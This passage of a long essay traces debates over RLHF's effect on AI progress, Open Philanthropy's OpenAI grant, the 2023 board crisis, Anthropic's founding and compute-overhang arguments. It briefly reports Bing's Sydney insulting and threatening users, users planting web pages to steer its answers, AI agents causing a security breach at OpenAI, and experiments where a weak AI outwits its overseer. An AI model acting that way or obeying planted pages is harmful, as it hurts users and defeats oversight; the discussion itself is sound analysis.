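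Schulman could judge better than most people what OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with the company's public fine-tuning service. He said that somebody with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close". One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, he said, because a model has trouble fitting text that it would not have produced itself, even when the text is excellent. It would have taken several rounds of people correcting the model's own outputs, which could have come "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial" work. His answer supports Christiano's conclusion more than Christiano's wording, because the substitute needs repeated human correction and, as Schulman said, looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

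In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that, if Gwern was right, RLHF determined whether such a product could make money.

But Gwern was guessing about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and supervised training can be done well or badly. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, which suggests poor data, because text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA were trained without RLHF and didn't do this. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages there to steer its answers. Habryka admitted that bad data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised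 training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. Sydney shows that a careless launch can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about RLHF.

Three months later, supervised fine-tuning had its most impressive result. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and chose or wrote the other 250 by hand. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new requests. The table shows how often they rated LIMA's answer as good or better.

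| Compared with | LIMA as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that a model learns almost everything it knows from its original training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it a style. Adding 30 sample conversations to the later training raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent. If they are right, RLHF in 2022 was one of several ways to bring out abilities that GPT-3.5 already had.

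The result is less damaging to RLHF than the first row suggests. LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different underlying models, so the experiment didn't isolate the training method, and the percentages include ties. LIMA was also weaker where Habryka expected supervised training to be weak. It gave safe responses to 80 percent of 30 sensitive requests, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Its training data included only 13 examples of such requests, and more would probably have helped. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that writing good examples takes a lot of effort.

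Later comparisons have not settled the matter, partly because the training methods kept changing. *FLASK* (2023) compared a small open model with a version that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF version was better at logical thinking and worse at everything else tested, probably because its developers had used poorer data for RLHF. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) had experts in Islamic ethics compare models blind, and found that supervised fine-tuning on about 2,800 examples produced most of the gain. The experts preferred the fine-tuned model in 51 percent of judgments and the original in 14 percent. After further training on 5,400 preference comparisons, they preferred the new model to the fine-tuned one by only 28 to 21 percent, a difference that could have been chance. The study covers a narrow subject, and its preference training was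 simpler than full RLHF.

Companies have kept using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using them in that order usually gives the best results when developers can train a reliable reward model. Many researchers believe that supervised training teaches models to memorise, while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new problems. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the experiments behind this belief often failed to separate the effect of the method from differences in data, training and the strength of the original model.

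Reinforcement learning has since moved to the centre of model training, a change that *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates to 2025 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. But R1 learned to reason mainly from problems whose answers a computer can check, so its success shows little about what human ratings added in 2022.

The evidence mostly favours Christiano on the quality of ordinary answers, but Habryka has a better case on bad ones. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good responses only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids terrible responses. If so, supervised fine-tuning could have produced a chatbot that people loved but that worried OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI might still have released it, as Microsoft did with Sydney.

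### Speed, replacement and benefit

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that RLHF sped up AI, that someone else would soon have developed RLHF, and that its safety benefits outweighed the speed-up. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept any one of them without the others.

RLHF probably sped up AI. Christiano accepted this, though he estimated his own contribution at a few days. The estimates in weeks are guesses by two people with a stake in the answer, but they started far apart and ended up within a factor of about ten of each other. The effect looks large for the work of a few dozen people, though small compared with forecasts that run to years or decades.

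It is harder to say whether someone else would have done it. Christiano thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built the same thing or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see an RLHF team with no ties to Christiano's circle, but in 2022 there were hardly any. People from OpenAI had founded Anthropic, and DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper and since hired Irving. The lack of independent teams doesn't prove that outsiders would have been slow, because they had less reason to invent a method that OpenAI had already published.

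OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so on Christiano's account ChatGPT brought the public's awakening to AI forward by only about three and a half months. That is a good reason to think the ChatGPT launch mattered less than it seemed. But OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 as well, so the argument doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF.

If another team would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's work brought its safety uses forward by only a year, as it did its commercial uses. Habryka complained that people had told him their RLHF research was valuable because it might not otherwise happen, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that it was bound to happen. Christiano's own answer was consistent. He said his team started before the method was worth much money, which gave safety researchers several more years with it, and he expected that others would have developed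 it by the time it mattered commercially. The value of those years depends largely on the follow-up methods, which he had conceded mostly failed on the models of the time.

Suppose, as in the invented example in the background section, that each month of acceleration adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The acceleration attributed to RLHF in the table of estimates, from half a week to eight weeks, would then add between about 0.02 and 0.4 points. RLHF would have to remove more risk than that to reduce risk overall. Someone who thinks that RLHF laid the foundation for controlling much more capable systems will think it worth adding even 0.4 points, while someone who thinks that the whole approach will fail will find even 0.02 too much.

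One critic compared the case for RLHF to the case for gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that most of the experiments he wanted, such as watching a weak AI outwit a weak overseer, carried little danger. He accepted the comparison for riskier experiments and thought the decision to run them should depend on the risks and benefits. He also agreed that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work and said it was reasonable for outsiders to oversee it.

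Christiano thought the best argument against him was that people worried about safety had helped train large language models in the first place. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which partly supports Christiano's view.

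## 2018 to 2026: How OpenAI's supporters changed course, and the founding of Anthropic

After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the AI safety community still had a strong position there. Karnofsky was on the board, Christiano and Irving were doing alignment research, and Dario Amodei was one of the most senior researchers. By the end of 2023 all four had left, and the community's remaining allies on the board had tried to remove Altman and lost. Supporters withdrew at different times and for different reasons, and few said that supporting OpenAI had been a mistake.

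### OpenAI takes investors, and some researchers leave

On 11 March 2019, two years into Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's whole grant.

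The main safeguard was the nonprofit's board, which remained the highest authority. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), all investors signed paperwork stating that the nonprofit's duty to its mission came before profit, and that the company might never make any. So the board kept the legal power that Open Philanthropy had paid to influence. But OpenAI now depended on Microsoft's money and on employees with a stake in its profits, and either Microsoft or the employees could cripple it by leaving.

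Amodei did as much as anyone to make OpenAI worth investing in. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips, arguing that better safety research needed more capable models. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve with size. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

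At the end of December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving with several colleagues and that their new project, which became Anthropic, would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since said that the group believed models would keep improving as they got larger, but that size alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left over the Microsoft deal. He says it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust.

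It is only partly right to describe the split as OpenAI's safety team walking out, as people often do. By Hilton's count, four of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time were still there in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic, though he warned that this was not a complete picture. Most of OpenAI's interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network, did stop after its leader, Chris Olah, left to co-found Anthropic. But the new company's chief executive had led the scaling of GPT-3.

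Funders from the AI safety community backed them. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind a decade earlier, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

### The end of the grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI ended in 2020. Its grants database lists no later ones, and it doesn't appear to have published the in-depth review it had planned for the end of the term. Someone who couldn't find the review asked about it on the EA Forum, and the only reply was that OpenAI had become a limited-profit company with better sources of money.

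The person who asked had inferred that Open Philanthropy no longer saw OpenAI as a significant positive force. That is possible, but even a satisfied funder would have had little reason to keep subsidising a company that Microsoft was funding. Open Philanthropy may have carried out the review in private, but without a published version, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped funding OpenAI because it had changed its mind.

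Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the term ended. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reports finding no exact date or announcement for the resignation. Karnofsky had therefore remained on OpenAI's board for most of the year in which Anthropic, a competitor, got started. His engagement to Amodei had also given him a personal tie to OpenAI in 2017, when he was funding it.

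Karnofsky's successor was Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped found with $55 million. According to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky invited her to replace him. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September and cited her expertise in AI policy. Loeber thought the seat looked permanent, but a commenter on his timeline replied that the arrangement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could recommend a successor but not impose one. If so, Open Philanthropy's influence had come to depend on the other directors' goodwill.

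### Criticism and defence before the break

Few people in the AI safety community criticised OpenAI publicly in these years. In August 2020 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. He said he was asking about consequences and was not accusing anyone.

One commenter thought that OpenAI gave Christiano and Olah more engineers and support than they would have had elsewhere, but said they could easily change their mind. Another, who had worked at MIRI, objected that the question had no clear baseline. Comparing the present with a world in which everyone at an organisation vanishes can give a very different answer from comparing it with one in which the organisation collapses and its staff go elsewhere.

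Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, reread the exchange while writing *What just happened?* in 2026 and found that he had given Shimi's post a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did it because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he is now horrified at how "sycophantic" he had been. One vote did no great harm, but he cast it against a very mild question. If other people had the same fear, the lack of public criticism before ChatGPT is weak evidence of how many of them had doubts.

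In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee who had worked on WebGPT, partly defended the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He believed its leaders cared about existential risk. He also thought their critics mostly disagreed with them about facts, such as how suddenly AI would become powerful and whether experiments on capable models could solve alignment.

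He also wrote that OpenAI should put more into alignment, and that GPT-3 had created a somewhat competitive spirit around language models. If forced to guess, he would have said it was better for OpenAI to slow its capabilities work than to speed it up. Yet he recommended OpenAI as a great place to work on reducing existential risk. According to a reply in the comments, people at OpenAI commonly reconciled such views by reasoning that hardware and research elsewhere mostly determined when dangerous AI would arrive, and that it mattered more who built it. They also expected little useful alignment research to be done so far in advance, so losing some of that time didn't seem to matter much.

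Hilton wrote more critical reviews of the post in December 2023 and May 2024. In March 2026 he added a note withdrawing many of his opinions, and warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth".

Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant in January 2023. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and called the question "highly debatable". He said the grant was a separate matter because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions.

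His overall judgment of the grant is unclear. According to the transcript, he did not look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". Taken literally, this seems to mean that he thought it was middling. If the first negative is a transcription error, he considered it one of the better ones, which fits the rest of his answer better. Either way, he was defending the decision about five weeks after ChatGPT's release.

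On the EA Forum that year, one defender of the grant asked readers to suppose that it had sped up the race by 0.001 percent and made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. The defender argued that this would be an excellent trade, since 0.001 percent of ten years is less than an hour. Someone replied that the real speed-up was probably far larger. A critic of the grant thought that even a speed-up of 0.1 percent, or about four days in ten years, might outweigh the extra focus, but said a decent argument could change their mind.

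In the same discussion, a commenter guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who went to work at OpenAI had together brought powerful AI closer by between six months and three years, while conceding that most people would say less. If so, the effect of the $30 million was tiny by comparison. The grant was not responsible for most of these careers, but it helped to signal that OpenAI was a respectable place for such people to work. The commenter's estimate is far above the 8 to 16 weeks that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, although we would expect the whole staff's contribution to exceed that of a single product.

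### The attempt to remove Altman

By early 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members. Three then left within seven months, and Loeber records no replacements. His timeline gives these reasons for the main departures since 2018:

| Director | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | February 2018 | Potential conflicts of interest |
| Holden Karnofsky | Autumn 2021 | His wife's role at Anthropic |
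| Reid Hoffman | January 2023 | Potential conflicts with his investments |
| Shivon Zilis | March 2023 | None known |
| Will Hurd | July 2023 | His presidential campaign |

The stated reasons may be incomplete. Journalists reported that Musk left after failing to take control, and a commenter on the timeline cited a report that Altman had forced Hoffman out. The same commenter said the seats stayed empty because the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

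On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and did not cite a dispute about safety. Altman had reportedly wanted Toner off the board, however, for criticising OpenAI in a paper she had recently co-written. The paper contrasted the release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold its own chatbot back.

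Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Sutskever was among them and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board.

Open Philanthropy had justified its grant mainly by the chance to influence OpenAI from the inside. Six years later, a director whom Karnofsky had invited joined in using the board's strongest power, firing the CEO, and it failed. The directors had the legal authority to fire him, but they could not make employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Hilton had cited investors' promises to put the mission first, but these did not help because nobody had to break them to leave.

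Some of this was bad luck or bad tactics. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, later pointed out that traders on prediction markets had thought Altman might well stay out, and that if he had, critics would hardly have called the grant's influence underwhelming. On 18 November, less than a week before Altman returned, one EA Forum user saw a substantial chance that the dismissal would turn out to be a major blunder, and a smaller chance that it would be one of the best decisions ever made. Another worried that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the safety-minded directors.

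### 2024: Resignations, a letter and a job board

Jan Leike and Sutskever led the OpenAI team that was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Someone on the EA Forum took the promise as proof that Open Philanthropy's grant had been worthwhile. Another commenter noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's own supply grew at that rate until 2027, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1 percent of the 2027 total.

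Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly when it came close to AGI.

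Kokotajlo also refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. The public learned in May that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such agreements, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce them. When asked about them in 2022, Karnofsky had said that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one himself. Critics later complained that, as a former director, he could easily have found out.

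On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, *Time*). They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that whistleblower laws are little use when the danger is not yet illegal. They asked the companies to let employees criticise them and raise concerns anonymously. The signatories included Hilton and Daniel Ziegler, who had led the first experiments applying RLHF to language models.

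The career advisers at 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, also became more cautious. Their job board had been sending people to OpenAI for years. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked them to remove OpenAI from it. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety. Since the news in May, the board had stopped listing OpenAI jobs only loosely related to safety, but kept those in information security and direct safety work. Barnes did not regard a listing as an endorsement, and thought these jobs could still do good.

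This small change to a website came about four years after the grant ended. If the commenter's guess of six months to three years for the effect of people's careers was even roughly right, the change concerned something more important than the grant.

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, more than five years after leaving, when he joined the board of its nonprofit and the nonprofit's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices at the company. He said that AI had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem, which made the committee's job more important and harder. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining that board too. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit's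 board remains in charge of the business under an agreement OpenAI reached with regulators in October 2025. His appointment is a new version of Open Philanthropy's bet on a board seat, but this time no $30 million grant was involved.

### Calls for an accounting

In 2024, after the failed dismissal and the resignations, a LessWrong user argued that the grant had been so obviously bad from the start that independent people should re-examine every major decision involving its backers. The post named Karnofsky and Christiano, and complained that the grant had achieved little influence, lent OpenAI a reputation for safety and encouraged people to work there.

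Shlegeris replied that the critic had to show what was wrong with buying influence, since Open Philanthropy had never justified the grant as a way to speed up OpenAI. The critic answered that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support to be beneficial on its own. Someone else thought $30 million was still a reasonable price for a board seat at a future leader in AGI, and that the real mistake was putting so little effort into keeping it.

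They also disagreed about how to investigate. One commenter recommended following Google's engineers, who write up failures without blaming anyone so that people will speak openly. Another objected that this works when a manager is reviewing employees, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. A funder that spends a private fortune has no shareholders or voters who can demand a review.

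The funder's side has said little beyond Moskovitz's comments about the board. A forum user recalled Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, saying that the grant had led to good changes but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them. If that is true, some of the evidence for the grant may never become public.

Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, sounds more confident about its record as a whole. In August 2026 Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, said in an interview with Smith (2026) that its early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". The published interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a grantee that OpenAI had called in to analyse a security breach by its own AI agents, but does not mention the OpenAI grant. Berger may well be right about the other grants,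 but his claim does not replace the promised review.

### Did Anthropic correct the bet or repeat it?

Whether founding Anthropic corrected OpenAI's mistake or repeated it depends on what the mistake was. A company led by more careful people corrects it if the problem was trusting Altman or letting people who cared less about safety take control. But if the mistake was entering the race at all, Anthropic repeated it by adding another competitor to a field that OpenAI's founders had already made more crowded.

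Anthropic's early behaviour supports the first view. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which *What just happened?* counts to its credit. Few companies would give up the chance to launch the kind of product that later made OpenAI famous. However, Anthropic's decision delayed the public release of such a chatbot by only about half a year, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

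A company that follows this rule will not start a race but will keep up with any company that does. Anthropic did not stay behind for long. In March 2024, it released a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he explained why he thought the company should be at the frontier. Before giving his reasons, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and was "not exactly a neutral party". He said that a few years earlier he had not been sure a company could compete and still put safety first. He now thought Anthropic was doing both, though it might not last.

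He described three ways in which a leading company can reduce risk:

- It can invent safety measures that are cheap enough for competitors to copy.
- It can gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that rivals have to compete on safety too.
- It can study its own powerful and popular models and tell the world how they behave.

His model for the first was a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy had funded. Campaigners asked companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He thought that about half of the promises, perhaps more, had been kept. He said the goal was to make the situation better, not to make it good. He didn't think companies could reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government rules.

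The record so far fits this modest version of the case. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of holding back models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. OpenAI and DeepMind later copied the idea in looser policies. Anthropic has since made its own policy much less strict, apparently because of competition.

Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky replied that its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who wanted to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, since others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay in itself, but thought the loss of safety work would outweigh it.

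This is close to what Altman told Musk in 2015, when he argued that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. The argument is stronger now because several well-funded companies would carry on, but the people making it helped create that situation. Ngo complains that Anthropic ignores how much Amodei's racing at OpenAI contributed to the problem he now says he is solving. Karnofsky may still be right about what would happen if Anthropic quit today, but Amodei's past is a reason to doubt the same group's forecasts of how its next advance will affect everyone else.

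### Slowing down and selling shares

Anthropic's leaders say they want the whole field to slow down. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, answered that the United States could not pause because China would not.

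Some of Anthropic's staff found the company's position hard to accept. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

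On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its founders had expected the company to concentrate on research, but it now answers to public shareholders. This does not prevent it from slowing down, but a slowdown would now cost many more people money. Employees and a single large investor had already put OpenAI's board under heavy pressure in 2023.

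The same day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies. The ties are certainly stronger than they were in 2017. Ngo describes Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. One critic of Open Philanthropy thought that after the fight over Altman, the funder no longer minded attacks on OpenAI, but that anyone who wanted its money still took a slight risk by criticising Anthropic.

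Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the companies' quarrels than others do. But Anthropic's executives favour it, and Smith expects it to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes created by Anthropic and OpenAI share sales. One estimate put the resulting charitable assets at $370 billion. Coefficient Giving, which funded OpenAI in 2017, may get much of its future money from people who grew rich at an AI company.

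## 2023 to 2026: The argument that faster progress now means slower progress later

Most defenders of OpenAI, RLHF and Anthropic treated faster AI progress as a drawback and argued that something else outweighed it. A few argued that it might be beneficial. If AI advances early, while computing power is scarce, developers soon have to wait for more chips before each further step. If it advances late, unused chips have accumulated, and progress can jump as soon as somebody uses them. On this view, an early start leaves more time for safety work when systems are close to dangerous, which is when that work is most useful. In the background section's invented example, *c*, the risk added by each month of acceleration, would then be negative.

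*What just happened?* traces talk of such overhangs back at least to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. At that time, people treated an overhang as just something to consider when thinking about the future, and they only later cited it as a reason to speed up.

### Hardware, algorithms and money

A hardware overhang, meaning idle computing power, can grow without anyone working on AI. AI Impacts expects that many technologies never develop an overhang, because their progress is limited by how fast research into the technology itself advances. AI progress may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper even if the leading companies pause.

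An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has found or applied yet. One such method could suddenly multiply what existing chips can do, even if all of them are already in use. An investment overhang is money that people would invest in AI if they understood what it can already do. Christiano was partly referring to this when he compared low investment in language-model agents, and poor understanding of them, to "dry tinder".

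Using up one overhang can enlarge another. A better algorithm lets every idle chip do more, so publishing it reduces the algorithmic overhang but adds to the hardware overhang. Spending more on AI puts idle chips to work but also funds new chip factories.

### Two invented histories

Suppose in year 0 the largest AI training run uses 1 unit of computing power and 125 units are available. The supply doubles every year. While there is hardware to spare, companies can make their largest run ten times bigger each year. Once they use the whole supply, their runs can grow only as fast as it does. AI becomes dangerous with a run of 16,000 units, but a run of 1,000 units already brings it close enough for researchers to study the real problems in it.

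In the early history, companies start scaling up immediately. They reach 1,000 units in year 3, just as they run out of spare hardware. After that, the size of their runs only doubles each year, so the last 16-fold increase takes four years, and AI becomes dangerous in year 7.

In the late history, nobody scales up until year 4. Companies reach 1,000 units in year 7, when 16,000 are available, so supply doesn't slow them down and the last 16-fold increase takes only 1.2 years. Starting four years later delays dangerous AI by just 1.2 years and shortens the period when AI is close to dangerous from 4 years to 1.2.

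Which history is safer depends on how useful that time is. If a year of safety work near the danger is worth *k* earlier years, the early history provides the equivalent of 3 + 4*k* earlier years of work and the late one 7 + 1.2*k*, so the early one is safer if *k* is more than about 1.4.

But this assumes the supply of hardware grows at the same rate in both histories. Suppose instead that AI's early success attracts investors, who pay for more chips from year 3 onwards.

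| Yearly growth in supply after early success | Time near the danger, early history | Time near the danger, late history | Early history is better if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, as before | 4.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 5 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | no value is enough |

The late history may also have an investment boom, but it makes no difference there because companies already have more hardware than they can use. In the early history, a big enough boom removes the whole benefit of starting early. Whether acceleration helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on whether early success makes the hardware supply grow faster.

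Starting early also helps only if companies run out of spare hardware at the right time. If AI came close to being dangerous at 50 units and became dangerous at 800, companies would pass both points at full speed in either history, and starting early would only lose four years.

### Christiano's version and Altman's

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt when they realised their mistake. Similarly, slowing the growth of training runs would lead to faster growth later, starting from a lower level of spending. He thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion can't easily spend ten times more the next year.

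He also expected the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people had systems much closer to posing a risk, which amounts to a high value of *k*. But he concluded only that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, so on his account acceleration was still slightly harmful.

Altman went further a month later in OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In a passage that *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He wanted it soon because coordination seemed easier and there would be less of a compute overhang. The statement also proposed that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. That fits the argument, because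 such a limit would prolong the period when AI is close to being dangerous.

Two people outside OpenAI set out the case more fully in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither was fully convinced by it. They agreed that it would be safer still for AGI to arrive late and gradually, but thought this less likely than an early, gradual arrival. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most accepted that AI was risky. Later there might be more laboratories, in more countries and less concerned about safety. A ban on large training runs could also create an overhang, because hardware would keep improving during the ban.

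One commenter on that post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed, and that a company can only choose whether to accelerate. The commenter still favoured acceleration, using invented odds. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. If both cases are equally likely, the average chance is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 50 percent figure, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

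A reader of Altman's statement on LessWrong was puzzled by his claim about computing power, because companies in 2023 could still make their training runs much bigger, which would leave a lot of unused capacity if AGI arrived very soon. Someone replied that Altman was probably comparing this with a ten-year delay, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The reader accepted this but distinguished ten years of continued research from a ten-year pause followed by a sudden restart. Altman's argument is strongest against that kind of pause, but most of OpenAI's critics were asking for slower research.

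### Altman's chip factories

By early 2024, Altman was trying to start a chip venture code-named Tigris. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* describes it as an attempt to add another major company to an industry prone to bottlenecks. RealClearBooks' *The Bug in Sam Altman’s Industrial Revolution* (2024) says he hoped to raise $7 trillion for chip factories.

Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that, by Altman's own reasoning a year earlier, a larger supply of computing power makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. His plan would move the world down from the first row of the table above. He could have answered that companies would use the new chips as fast as factories made them, but then training runs would grow quickly at the stage when he had wanted progress to be slow.

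Ngo had heard Altman make the overhang argument in person in 2022 or 2023, and after learning of the chip plans he decided that Altman had not been sincere. The argument could be right even if Altman was insincere, and Christiano, who also used it, wasn't building chip factories. But the episode shows a practical weakness in the argument, which relies on scarce hardware to slow progress later, when the companies that speed up now will have more money and more reason to buy it. Alexander had a similar worry about OpenAI's statement as a whole. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared it to an oil company saying that it will carry on as normal but plans to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future.

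### The 2026 reassessment

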